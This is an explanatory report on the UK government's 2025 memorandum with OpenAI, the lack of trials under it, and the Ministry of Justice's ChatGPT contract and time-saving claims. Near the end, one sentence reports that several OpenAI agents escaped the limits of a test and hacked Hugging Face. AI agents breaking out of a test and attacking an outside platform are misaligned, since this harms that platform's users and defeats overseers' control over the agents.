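# The UK government's agreement with OpenAI and the absence of pilots under it

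## What the government and OpenAI agreed in July 2025

UKTN reported in March 2026 that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had run no trials under the memorandum of understanding it signed with OpenAI in July 2025 (*No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*, 2026). Two months earlier, the government had announced in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions in its national plan for AI.

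When DSIT signed the memorandum, it was the ministry responsible for AI strategy and for getting the rest of the public sector to use AI. In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided DSIT's functions among other departments. Under *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the Cabinet Office took over both responsibilities, along with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Any pilot under the memorandum would now presumably fall to a department that did not sign it.

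OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the language models behind it. In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI (2025) described the UK as one of its top three markets for paid subscribers. Its London office, which opened in 2023 as its first abroad, had grown to more than 100 staff.

The national plan is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told MPs that he had commissioned it in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and chair of a public body that funds cutting-edge research (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025). Clifford's 50 recommendations cover the foundations of an AI industry (computing power, data, skills and regulation), the use of AI across the economy, and support for British AI companies (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*,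 2025). He proposed AI Growth Zones for data centres, where the government eases planning approval and access to power. He also wanted the state to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI products in public services. Ministers adopted that advice as "Scan, Pilot, Scale", which means looking for promising tools, testing them, and extending the ones that work (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response*, 2025).

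A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. Imperial College London says it sets out the general terms of a partnership and shows that the parties are working towards a binding agreement, without being one. Under English law, a judge can still find a contract in a document with that title if the parties' intentions and behaviour point that way, according to Lexis+ UK's summary of *Sundorne Products v Geminor*, a 2024 High Court case. Lawyers therefore tell clients to specify which parts are binding and which are not. *Memorandums of Understanding*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird on a 2025 case, lists this advice first among its lessons. DSIT and OpenAI ended their memorandum by declaring all of it voluntary and not legally binding, so neither side could expect a court to penalise the other for doing nothing.

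### The text, part by part

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, is about 500 words long. Its first section discusses the promise of AI in general and uses "will" mostly for predictions, such as that AI "will be a powerful tool" in the hands of citizens. The next three sections contain the undertakings. Each has one sentence on what the parties will do, followed by a longer list of what this may include.

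| Part | What the parties "will" do | What this "may" include |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption in the public and private sectors | Collaborate to identify opportunities for deploying advanced AI models | Cross-departmental initiatives in areas such as justice, defence and security, and education technology; exploring deployment in the public sector; skills workshops; work on public engagement |
| Infrastructure | Identify potential routes to deliver the Action Plan's infrastructure priorities | Exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones; joint efforts on training, evaluating and deploying models; exploring new research infrastructure |
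| Technical information exchange | Collaborate to improve understanding of AI capabilities and security risks, and to mitigate those risks | Expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the AI Security Institute, with a new programme for sharing technical information; safety research; developing safeguards |

On public services, the firm promise is to identify opportunities, which is the "scan" stage of the government's own formula. DSIT and OpenAI would look together for uses of AI that might help civil servants work faster, or help small businesses and citizens find their way through public services. A few meetings and a list of ideas would fulfil that promise. Anything resembling a test with real users is in the right-hand column, and even there the wording is loose. The closest phrase to a pilot is "demonstrating best use of cutting-edge technology in the UK". The words "pilot" and "trial"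 do not appear in the document. The parties also did not name a service to start with, a date, a budget, an official in charge or a result that would count as success.

DSIT made no promise about trials in the memorandum, so it did not break one by running none, as was reported in March 2026. It is still fair to ask whether DSIT and OpenAI identified any opportunities, but they did not set out a way to determine this.

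The commitments on infrastructure are weaker still. The parties will identify "potential routes", and this may include "exploring" whether OpenAI takes part in AI Growth Zones. OpenAI did not undertake to build or pay for anything. The parties also used "sovereign" more loosely than Clifford had. He applied it to computing power that the public sector owns or allocates, and called privately owned data centres on British soil "domestic" compute, which would ordinarily include an OpenAI data centre in a Growth Zone. In the memorandum, the two sides explained "sovereign AI" as the UK continuing to drive critical research and taking an active part in developing the technology, both of which it could do on computers owned by others.

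The section on technical information is the most solid of the three. In its "will" sentence, the parties go beyond identifying things and undertake to mitigate security risks as well as understand them. The section also builds on an existing partnership between OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. However, its only concrete new element, an information-sharing programme, is among the things that "may" happen.

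Under its closing clause, the memorandum is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which means that contracts between the government and OpenAI, existing or future, stand on their own terms. The last sentence is awkwardly worded: the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". The sensible reading is that signing neither gave OpenAI an advantage in selling to the government nor barred it from doing so. DSIT has read it similarly. A spokesperson said in July 2025 that any later purchase would have to go through the usual processes. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the department, called the 2025 memoranda with AI companies a "framework for voluntary collaboration" to which the ordinary procurement rules still applied (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Competition*).

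Within days, an article in the trade paper Computing, *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*, pointed out that the agreement had no performance indicators, "or indeed any way to judge success", and attributed this to its voluntary status. That does not fully explain the omission, because the Action Plan was not a contract either, yet the government's response to it went through the recommendations one by one and attached delivery dates. A voluntary agreement can still include a plan to test one tool in one department by the following spring. DSIT and OpenAI chose not to include one, and they do not seem to have added one later. In March 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence: Procurement*, Narayan (2026) named none, but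 referred the questioner to the published memoranda and gave examples of work in progress, including a collaboration between OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice.

### How Kyle, Altman and the press releases presented it

Kyle signed for the government and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for the company. DSIT announced the signing in a press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, whose full headline added that the work would "turbocharge the UK's AI infrastructure and transform public services". DSIT was much more cautious in the body of the release, writing that OpenAI "could look to invest in" Growth Zones and that the partnership "will explore" where to deploy AI in justice, defence and education. It stated that none of this is legally binding in the notes to editors at the end.

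The press release overstates one part of the memorandum and understates another. DSIT told journalists that OpenAI "will" share more technical information with the AI Security Institute, but the signed text has only "may". DSIT also wrote that the company "could" work with government to identify useful applications in public services, although this is the one thing on public services that the parties had agreed they "will" do.

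Kyle, the Technology Secretary, went further than either document. He said AI would be fundamental to change across the country, from "fixing the NHS" to widening opportunity and raising economic growth. The memorandum contains nothing about health. Kyle also said the partnership would create "high-paid tech jobs" and drive investment in infrastructure. The jobs were part of OpenAI's plan to expand its London office, which the company confirmed the same day but which is not part of the memorandum. The investment was still something to explore. Altman said it was time to deliver on the Action Plan's goals by "turning ambition to action".

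OpenAI's announcement was the clearest of them about the memorandum's non-binding status. It uses similar language about growth and includes the same quotations from Kyle and Altman, but its main text introduces the memorandum's contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

In its release, the government cited £2 billion from the Spending Review for the Action Plan as a whole and up to £500 million for "sovereign AI", to spend on backing British companies and partnering with firms "like OpenAI". Both sums were for existing programmes, and no part of either was set aside for work under the memorandum.

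Both announcements also mentioned tools that civil servants were already using. OpenAI's models ran parts of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for the civil service. One of these, Consult, used GPT-4o to sort the public's responses to government consultations, which DSIT says takes officials weeks and the software minutes. The government had also built a chatbot on OpenAI's technology to help small businesses find advice on GOV.UK, the government's website. The examples were meant to show that the partnership had substance. They also show that departments could build with OpenAI's models and use the results before the memorandum existed, so the number of trials "under the memorandum" doesn't reliably show how much OpenAI technology the government uses.

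### The objections of July 2025 and the minister's reply

In the first week, critics mainly complained that the agreement contained almost nothing and that it gave away something valuable, though the two complaints are hard to reconcile.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail". The BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services* quotes Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and civil rights, calling it "hopelessly vague". Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* described its tasks as "positive-sounding, but ultimately vague". They were right about the text as signed. The agreement's defenders hardly disputed this, but argued that vagueness was normal at this stage. In City AM's *Labour's OpenAI deal lacks transparency*, supporters described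 the agreement as a prudent early step in a strategy that was still developing. That defence was reasonable in July 2025, but it gets weaker with each month in which nothing more specific follows.

The other complaint concerned public data. The BBC reported that the agreement "could give OpenAI access to government data". Martha Dark, Foxglove's co-executive director, said the government held a "treasure trove of public data" that would be commercially valuable for training the next version of ChatGPT. Onwurah wanted assurances about which public data OpenAI could train on, and wanted the data to be kept in the UK and under UK data protection law. She cited earlier public procurement failures, including the Horizon scandal, in which faulty Post Office software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers.

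DSIT's spokesperson replied at once that the partnership did not give OpenAI access to government datasets. Narayan (2025) responded formally on 17 September 2025 in *OpenAI: Data Protection*, an answer to a parliamentary question about safeguards for public data. Narayan wrote that the memorandum "does not grant access to public data" and does not commit the government to any spending. Narayan added that OpenAI, like any organisation, had to comply with UK data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces.

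This is a correct account of the document. The word "data" does not occur in it, and the information-sharing programme it mentions is for technical information about AI models, which DSIT's press release describes as flowing from OpenAI to the AI Security Institute. But Onwurah had asked for an assurance about future access, and a text that never mentions data cannot provide one. Consult was already putting what members of the public had written to the government through an OpenAI model. What a supplier may do with such material depends on the contracts for individual tools, which the memorandum did not address.

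Narayan's answer also did not address a third worry, about dependence on American companies. Donald Campbell, who works for Foxglove, argued that the deal would do the opposite of building sovereign AI and leave the UK a "rule taker from Silicon Valley" (Campbell (2025), in *Keir Starmer's Government is Sleepwalking Britain*). He pointed to OpenAI's programme for foreign governments, launched earlier in 2025, which offered to help them build sovereign AI "in coordination with the U.S. government". Much of this is a prediction about where such agreements lead, since a memorandum under which nobody buys or installs anything does not by itself tie a department to a supplier.

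Megan Kirkwood, a researcher on competition in digital markets, noted that the government had signed a similar agreement with Google Cloud earlier that July. A government source told the Guardian that the Google agreement had not gone out to public tender because no money was changing hands (Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*). If officials applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, the company could offer a department a free pilot without competing for it, and staff might be used to the product by the time a paid contract came up. The closing clause on procurement would do little to prevent this, because a free pilot is not a purchase.

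## The freedom of information request and what the answer established

Valliance, a consultancy that describes itself as "AI-native", asked DSIT how soon the public would benefit from the memorandum, which problems the government was prioritising, and how many projects had moved beyond experiments (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*). DSIT answered that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI", UKTN reported on 23 March 2026.

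DSIT had not started any pilots, which is a worse answer than the question about projects required. A department with five small pilots under way could truthfully have replied that none had got past the experimental stage.

Neither UKTN nor Lagonsin reported what DSIT replied about its priorities or about when the public would benefit. A list of priorities would have been good evidence of whether DSIT and OpenAI had identified opportunities, the one thing they said they would do on public services.

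UKTN and Lagonsin both reported seven months without a trial, while TV360 Nigeria's *UK-OpenAI Partnership Faces Scrutiny Over Lack Of Progress* reported eight. The government published the memorandum on 21 July 2025, so seven months had passed on 21 February 2026 and eight on 21 March. The seven months presumably run to the date Valliance sent its request or DSIT answered it, and the eight to the news coverage. The difference is minor, but DSIT's answer can't cover the weeks after officials wrote it.

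### How a freedom of information request works

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a public body for recorded information without giving a reason. The body normally has 20 working days to confirm whether it holds the information. If it does, it must either release the information or explain which exemption allows it to refuse.

DSIT's *Response* (2025) to an earlier request is a typical case. On 14 March 2025, someone asked for the prompts that four ministers, including the science minister Lord Vallance, had typed into ChatGPT and similar systems in their official capacity, along with the answers. DSIT replied on 10 April, the nineteenth working day, confirming that it held the material but refusing to release it.

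The Act gives a right only to recorded information. Officials don't have to write a new document, form an opinion or make a forecast to satisfy a requester. Valliance's question about when the public might see value was therefore poorly suited to a request under the Act. Unless somebody in DSIT had written down a target date, the department had nothing to disclose, and an empty answer would show only that no such document existed.

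The restriction to recorded information matters much less for trials. A demonstration or an informal conversation might leave no record, but a test with real staff or members of the public produces paperwork, since someone has to approve it, choose the participants and check how the tool handles personal data. DSIT also stated that it had not undertaken any trials, which goes further than saying it had no records of any. The statement is probably reliable, because a department has little reason to understate its achievements in a letter that the recipient can publish.

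### One department and one memorandum

It is safe to conclude that by early 2026 DSIT had run no trial that it regarded as falling under the memorandum. Several reports made broader claims that do not follow from DSIT's sentence. UKTN reported in its headline that no "OpenAI trials" had taken place since the signing, omitting the words "under the memorandum". TV360 Nigeria wrote that the deal had yet to deliver any confirmed pilots "across government departments", although Valliance had asked only one department. The summary of a June article, *UK signs AI deal with ElevenLabs for public service voice AI* (Stan, 2026), stated that the OpenAI deal had "produced nothing".

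Departments answer requests under the Act separately, so Valliance would have had to write to the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions to find out what they had tried. This leaves a larger gap than it would for most ministries, because a good part of DSIT's job was to get other departments to use technology. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as Technology Secretary, described this work to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 3 March 2026 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She said DSIT was helping the work and pensions and health departments to modernise their systems, and that she expected each success to build the trust needed for the next. The government and OpenAI also envisaged "cross-departmental initiatives" in the memorandum. If they had tested something in jobcentres, the Department for Work and Pensions might well hold the records.

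Still, DSIT signed the agreement, so it would be strange for another department to run a trial under it without DSIT knowing, and stranger for DSIT to know and not mention the trial when asked about progress.

The word "under" is harder to interpret, because DSIT and OpenAI set out no procedure for bringing a project under the memorandum, such as a register or a joint board that approves proposals. DSIT can therefore largely decide for itself whether a given trial counts.

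OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* says that the company's agreement with the Ministry of Justice followed "a successful pilot", which had shown time savings in writing, legal work, research and document analysis. So at least one department had tested OpenAI's technology, and in justice, an area the memorandum names. DSIT's answer does not mention this pilot, perhaps because DSIT did not run it and the ministry may have arranged it separately. The answer also does not cover Humphrey and Consult, the civil service tools that already used OpenAI's models in July 2025.

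DSIT's answer shows that the department had not used the memorandum to start a new test of its own. It does not show how much of OpenAI's technology the government uses, which could be a great deal or hardly any.

Kendall's evidence to the Lords committee fits this. Lord Ranger of Northwood asked which AI tools had proved most useful in government so far. Kendall gave three examples:

- jobcentre staff in Wales who had started using AI, on their own initiative, to help people write CVs
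- a primary school in Leicester with personalised AI tutors
- the NHS, for earlier diagnosis and for the letters that GPs have to write

Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, had already told the peers that a chat interface for GOV.UK was "testing very well". Nobody in the session, including the peers asking the questions, mentioned the agreement with OpenAI.

This is weak evidence. Kendall was giving "very quick examples" at the end of a session that was running late, and two of them came from her previous department and her own constituency. But a promising DSIT pilot with OpenAI would have been a natural example to mention. The jobcentre example also suggests how much a count of formal trials can miss. By Kendall's account, staff there had long queues of people needing help and simply began using a tool.

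### The minister's answer on deliverables

An MP tabled the question about "specific, measurable deliverables" from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 9 March 2026, when DSIT was presumably still dealing with Valliance's request or had only just finished with it. Narayan replied on 18 March, five days before UKTN's article.

Narayan did not answer the yes-or-no question and instead wrote that the government had signed the memoranda "to support industry cooperation" and that the MP could read their "full details" on GOV.UK. If the published text is complete, the answer for OpenAI is no, because that text contains no deliverables.

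The MP had asked what the companies had agreed to deliver, but Narayan then described work in progress. Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, and OpenAI was collaborating with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation". The AI Security Institute was looking for vulnerabilities in the companies' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "dozens of such issues" before release. These fixes are the closest thing to a measured result in the answer, but OpenAI was already working with the Institute before it signed the memorandum, and Narayan did not claim that the memorandum had led to them.

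DSIT's two answers are consistent with each other, because one concerned trials by DSIT and the other concerned collaboration across government. But the lack of a list of what belongs to the memorandum was convenient for the government, which could point to the Ministry of Justice when asked about results and leave out the ministry's pilot when asked about trials. DSIT could have settled the matter by publishing even a very short list of the projects it attributes to the agreement.

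On 24 March, the day after UKTN's article, Narayan answered a question about the government's reliance on a few large American companies, stressing that AI partnerships should benefit the UK's own AI sector and build "long-term UK capability". The MP had tabled the question on 12 March, before the article appeared, so the answer was not a response to the disclosure.

### Was it a failure of delivery?

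Commenting on the answer, Valliance's co-founder Tarek Nseir told reporters that the UK had plenty of ambition and spending, "but in truth the issue is in delivery". Nseir said the public would lose trust and businesses would hesitate if the government's flagship partnerships brought no visible progress. In longer comments that Lagonsin published, Nseir also warned of "growing cynicism" about AI and of the UK "slipping further behind".

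Valliance sells advice on AI, so it stands to gain from the view that clients have the money and ambition and lack only the ability to carry out their plans. Lagonsin noted that advisory firms have profited from companies' uncertainty about where AI pays off. This doesn't cast doubt on the finding, which rests on DSIT's own words, but it is a reason to be more careful with Nseir's interpretation.

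Calling the absence of pilots a failure of delivery assumes that somebody meant to run one and did not manage it. That may have happened. Ministers advertised the agreement as a way to transform public services, and officials may have planned pilots but run out of time or money. The memorandum came with no budget, so any department that wanted a pilot would have had to pay for its share from existing funds or accept one from OpenAI for free.

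But perhaps nobody ever planned a trial. The memorandum may have been meant to announce a friendly relationship, which it had largely done by the evening of 21 July 2025. Or the departments that wanted OpenAI's products may have got them by other routes and not needed DSIT's agreement, in which case the lack of trials is not much of a failure.

DSIT's one-sentence answer does not show which of these explanations is right. The memorandum includes no pilot, and eight months later Narayan failed to name a single deliverable, which both suggest that nobody had planned one. Internal records would be much better evidence, because they could show how often DSIT and OpenAI met, which ideas they discussed, and whether anyone drafted a plan for a pilot and who turned it down. Valliance was seeking roughly this kind of information when it asked about priorities, but a request for the minutes of meetings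 between the two sides since July 2025 would have been harder to answer in one sentence.

Nseir's argument that company leaders decide whether to adopt AI quickly by watching public services is weaker. Lagonsin reported that, on official figures, only a minority of British companies use AI. However, Mian told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that "lots of countries" were seeing slow adoption by businesses. Such a widespread problem is unlikely to owe much to one British memorandum that most managers have probably never heard of.

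Lagonsin also cited a figure of £4 billion for AI contracts across Whitehall alongside the disclosure. This could mislead, because the memorandum committed the government to no spending, as Narayan had told Parliament in September 2025. The lack of trials therefore does not mean money was wasted. Officials did spend time on the agreement, though, and the government will arguably have somewhat less credibility the next time it announces a partnership of this kind.

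UKTN pointed out that some people would not regret the absence of trials. People who want the UK to develop its own AI industry had complained that the government seemed to prefer large American companies. OpenAI had also just faced a backlash over a partnership with the US Department of War, parts of which it then amended. Foxglove's Donald Campbell had warned in 2025 that the memorandum would increase dependence on Silicon Valley, and anyone who shared that worry could reasonably be pleased that DSIT had done so little with it. The absence of trials is therefore a failure only for those who wanted them, as the government had said it did in its press release.

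### The memorandum since March 2026

Neither the government nor OpenAI appears to have announced a trial under the memorandum since the disclosure. Stan reported that in June 2026 Narayan signed another such agreement with ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, to explore how the technology could improve public services. By then OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, its planned data centre project. When an MP asked how the government would prevent further such withdrawals, Narayan replied that investment decisions "are a matter for private companies" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026)).

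Responsibility for the memorandum became harder to trace after a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in July 2026. Within days his government set up an AI Taskforce to lead on AI strategy and public sector adoption (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Narayan leads the Taskforce and now attends Cabinet. Lord Vallance, a former DSIT minister, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister.

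According to the Cabinet Office fact sheet on the changes, the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, moved from DSIT to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Trying an OpenAI tool on GOV.UK would now require people from at least two departments, whereas the policy and digital teams were previously both in DSIT.

The Cabinet Office did not mention the memorandum in either announcement, or explain who would take over DSIT's agreements with companies. The Taskforce is the most likely to get this one, since it is responsible for public sector adoption. MPs would still send questions about the agreement to Narayan, who answered earlier ones in September 2025 and March 2026, and by September 2026 was AI minister across the Cabinet Office and the new business department.

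The Taskforce is also very different from the memorandum. Burnham's government modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which it praised for its "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". DSIT and OpenAI never named anyone responsible for the memorandum's results.

Since the summer, the government has focused its publicity on British suppliers. In August it announced a competition for British AI start-ups to work on problems in public services, described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). On 2 December Narayan named the first two winners of a scheme to help British AI companies develop new technology, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Neither programme prevents a department from working with OpenAI. But if the Taskforce is looking for pilots, it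 now has candidates that come with funding, which the memorandum never offered.

DSIT and OpenAI set no end date or review date for the memorandum, so it formally remains in effect until one of them withdraws.

MPs seem to have moved on to other worries about OpenAI. Chi Onwurah, who criticised the agreement in 2025, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked about OpenAI but not about the memorandum. Her questions about the company concerned an incident in July, when several of its AI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

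## ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

According to a summary of the Guardian's reporting by the news website Claw Times, DSIT named one result when the newspaper asked what had come of the memorandum. This was an October 2025 agreement that let Ministry of Justice staff use ChatGPT and keep their data in the UK. The ministry is responsible for courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales.

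Under the agreement, 2,500 employees got ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The ministry also became the first customer to use OpenAI's UK data residency, which stores a customer's saved data on servers in the UK. David Lammy, the Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, announced the storage option on 23 October at an OpenAI conference in London, and it opened to other British business customers the next day.

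The Ministry of Justice's press release, *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, is mostly about data storage in the UK. It calls this a "landmark plan" that the ministry's partnership with OpenAI had secured for British businesses. It doesn't mention the 2,500 licences, a figure that comes from OpenAI's announcement. The ministry presented its software purchase as a boost to the economy.

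### The pilot before the purchase

The Ministry of Justice's undated web page *AI Assistants* gives results for the pilot that OpenAI had called successful. More than 2,000 staff in human resources, policy, probation and the courts service were using either ChatGPT Enterprise or Copilot, Microsoft's rival assistant, and saving about 30 minutes a day on average. The page also quotes four happy users, including one with ADHD who called summaries of long reports "a lifesaver".

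Because the ministry pooled the two products, its figures don't show how many people used ChatGPT or whether it saved them more time than Copilot did. The ministry doesn't explain how it arrived at the 30-minute figure. It may have timed people at work or asked them, and people who like a new tool tend to overestimate how much time it saves. The ministry also doesn't mention a comparison group or a check for errors in what the assistants wrote. It does not appear to have published an evaluation.

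The start date is also missing, but the pilot was probably running before DSIT and OpenAI signed the memorandum on 21 July 2025. The ministry already had its 2,000 users when it said on the same web page that it planned a full rollout in "the second half of 2025".

Ministry staff were almost certainly using ChatGPT Enterprise before the memorandum existed. Franzi Hasford, a fellow in the ministry's AI unit, wrote in a blog post, *What I learned from co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025), that ChatGPT Enterprise had helped to draft, summarise and criticise the plan's many versions. The plan is the ministry's own three-year plan for AI, separate from the national one. The ministry published it on 31 July, ten days after the memorandum and after what Hasford described as months of talks with interested parties. Ten days is hardly enough to draft such a plan, revise it repeatedly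 and get ministers to approve it.

Hasford also gave a more candid account of the results than the ministry did on its web page. The AI's first version of the plan was polished, but it tried to cover everything and avoided the difficult choices.

The ministry's pilot was under way before the memorandum, so the memorandum cannot have caused it, and the ministry did not need the memorandum to discover that ChatGPT might be useful. At most, the memorandum could have influenced the later decision to buy licences or the terms on which OpenAI stored the data.

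### What the ministry paid

City AM's *UK justice ministry adopts ChatGPT to cut red tape* put the total contract award at £6.75 million over two years from October 2025. The award allows for many more than 2,500 licences, so dividing it among 2,500 people, which gives £1,350 per person per year, overstates the price of each licence.

The award notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's public database of contracts, is titled "MoJ Foundational AI Tool Licence procurement". It lists the supplier as CDW Limited, which resells other companies' technology, and the value as "£1 to £6,753,400". The notice does not name OpenAI, but the contract, the Ministry of Justice's *Order Form for Competed Goods and Services*, refers to data protection terms signed with OpenAI.

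According to the order form, the ministry pays £844,175 for 2,500 licences for the first twelve months. That is about £338 per person per year, or £28 a month, a quarter of the figure that press reports imply. The larger sum, £6,753,400, is an estimate of the total if the ministry expands to 10,000 licences and takes up an optional second year. It is exactly eight times £844,175 because it covers four times as many licences for twice as long.

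The ministry redacted the detailed specification and the price breakdown, so the contract could include some extras. But the order form describes the first-year sum only as the price of licences, which CDW delivers by sending licence keys electronically.

At this price, the ministry would recover its money even if officials saved far less than 30 minutes a day. If an hour of an official's time costs £20, a licence pays for itself once it saves 17 hours a year, which is under five minutes per working day. This excludes the cost of training and of checking the AI's work, but the ministry risked fairly little money on the purchase.

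It is less clear whether OpenAI had to compete for the contract. CDW won a "mini-competition", in which a buyer invites bids from suppliers already qualified under a wider agreement. Bidding closed on 8 September 2025. The order form's section for an implementation plan contains only a note that a pilot of the winning product was in place and that no further work was needed.

Megan Kirkwood, the researcher who had criticised the memorandum in July, argued that OpenAI had promoted AI in public services and then put itself at the top of the procurement queue (Kirkwood (2025), in *Despite Risks, the UK's Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*). The note about the pilot gives this some support, since a product that staff already use has an advantage, though the ministry had also tried Copilot. Because the specification is redacted, it is impossible to tell whether sellers of other AI assistants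 could bid, or only other resellers of ChatGPT.

The order form also has an appendix for key performance indicators, marked "Not used". The lack of indicators matters less in a licence contract than it did in the memorandum, because a reseller has no control over whether officials find the product helpful. The ministry would have to set its own test of success, and it hasn't published one.

### What UK data residency covers

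The UK option applies to saved material. OpenAI's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists conversations, uploaded files, images, customised versions of the chatbot and ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. OpenAI keeps all of these and their backups in the UK, and Enterprise customers pay nothing extra.

The arrangement to store conversations in the UK does not cover inference, the step in which OpenAI runs text through its model to answer a request, such as an official asking ChatGPT to summarise a document. OpenAI guarantees the location of inference only for customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. It may therefore process a British official's request in a data centre abroad before storing the conversation in the UK. Login details, billing information and anything that staff send to outside services,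 for example through a web search, may also leave the country.

In its press release, the ministry called the servers "sovereign" and took credit for securing the option. OpenAI had offered the same kind of storage in Europe since February 2025. By 27 October, it had extended the offer to nine more countries, including the UK, India and Japan, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). British customers would probably have got the option soon without the ministry, though having a large government customer may have led OpenAI to offer it in the UK earlier. The option was not available during the pilot or the first three weeks of the contract, which began on 1 October. The ministry has not explained where OpenAI kept the conversations from that period.

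Data stored in Britain can still be within the reach of American courts. A provider covered by the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* must hand over data within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Congress added this rule in the CLOUD Act of 2018. Microsoft had refused to give investigators emails it stored in Ireland, and the new law settled the dispute before the Supreme Court could rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) explains.

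American authorities could seize any particular item of data on OpenAI's UK servers, but they could not simply take all of it, although Kirkwood concluded that they could. Swire and Daskal, in a guide to the Act for readers outside the United States, explain that investigators need a warrant to read the contents of communications. An independent judge must find probable cause that a specific crime took place and that the account contains evidence of it. The company can contest the order, for example because it conflicts with another country's law. An American prosecutor would rarely have a case for reading a British official's draft briefings, so the everyday risk seems small. The risk still depends on American courts and on OpenAI's willingness to object, neither of which the ministry controls.

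Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice's OpenAI deal paves way to sovereign AI* raised a potentially bigger risk, that a foreign government could stop an American company from supplying its service. Storing data in the UK would not prevent this. The ministry's old conversations would still be in the country, but its staff would lose access to ChatGPT.

No one in central government seems to have studied these questions across departments. In March 2026 an MP asked about government data held by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and a DSIT minister replied that the department had made no central assessment of the CLOUD Act (Murray (2026), in *Digital Service Providers*). When another MP asked in October 2025 whether the government would audit OpenAI's UK storage, Narayan pointed to planned regulation of data centres and wrote that questions about contracts were for the department concerned.

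The Ministry of Justice redacted the data protection terms from its published contract with OpenAI. This makes it hard to settle a concern critics raised in July 2025, that OpenAI might train future models on public data. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. If the ministry kept that default, its data is not being used for training, but outsiders have to take this on trust.

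### Justice Transcribe and the 240,000 days

On the day of the OpenAI announcement, Lammy also announced that more than 1,000 probation officers would get Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes their meetings with people on probation and turns them into notes. The ministry calls it an in-house tool and announced it "separately" from the OpenAI deal, but covered both in one press release, which included an estimate that AI would save 240,000 days a year.

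The ministry wrote that AI technology across the whole department was expected to save "up to" 240,000 days, but left out "up to" in the summary at the top. The estimate was not for either tool alone, though City AM attributed it to the ChatGPT rollout. The ministry did not explain how the estimate was made or whether a "day" meant a working day.

The ministry's own pilot figures show that ChatGPT could account for only a small part of the 240,000 days. If 2,500 people each saved half an hour on 220 working days a year, they would save 275,000 hours, or about 37,000 working days of seven and a half hours. Saving 240,000 days at that rate would take more than 16,000 users.

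The evidence for Justice Transcribe is better, at least on how much people use it. The Ministry of Justice counted 150,000 meetings since 7 October 2025 in its first release of *Justice Transcribe Data*, in February 2026. The total reached 800,000 by early June and 1.2 million by late July. By 14 September it was above 1.5 million, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a website on the plan's first year.

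The ministry estimated the time saved by multiplying the number of meetings by ten minutes, a figure the probation service suggested as "a broad operational assumption". On that basis, 1.2 million meetings saved 200,000 hours. Nobody appears to have measured the actual saving, and the ministry calls the result "an illustrative estimate only". Officers rated the tool 4.7 out of 5 stars in 63,000 in-app reviews, although the ministry cautions that these were voluntary and may not represent all users.

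In June the ministry also forecast that Justice Transcribe would save 450,000 hours a year. It told the press that this was 18,750 "calendar days" (Dunton (2026), in *Lammy*), dividing the hours by 24. Working days would be a more natural unit, and at 7.5 hours each the saving would be 60,000 days. If the October estimate of 240,000 days was in working days, Justice Transcribe would supply a quarter of it. Even with the 37,000 days for ChatGPT, most of the estimate would have to come from something else.

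The forecast is reasonable about the number of meetings. Between early June and mid-September, officers used the tool in about 700,000 meetings, or roughly 2.5 million a year. If it saves ten minutes per meeting, that is a little over 400,000 hours a year. If it saves only five, because officers spend time correcting the notes, the total is half that.

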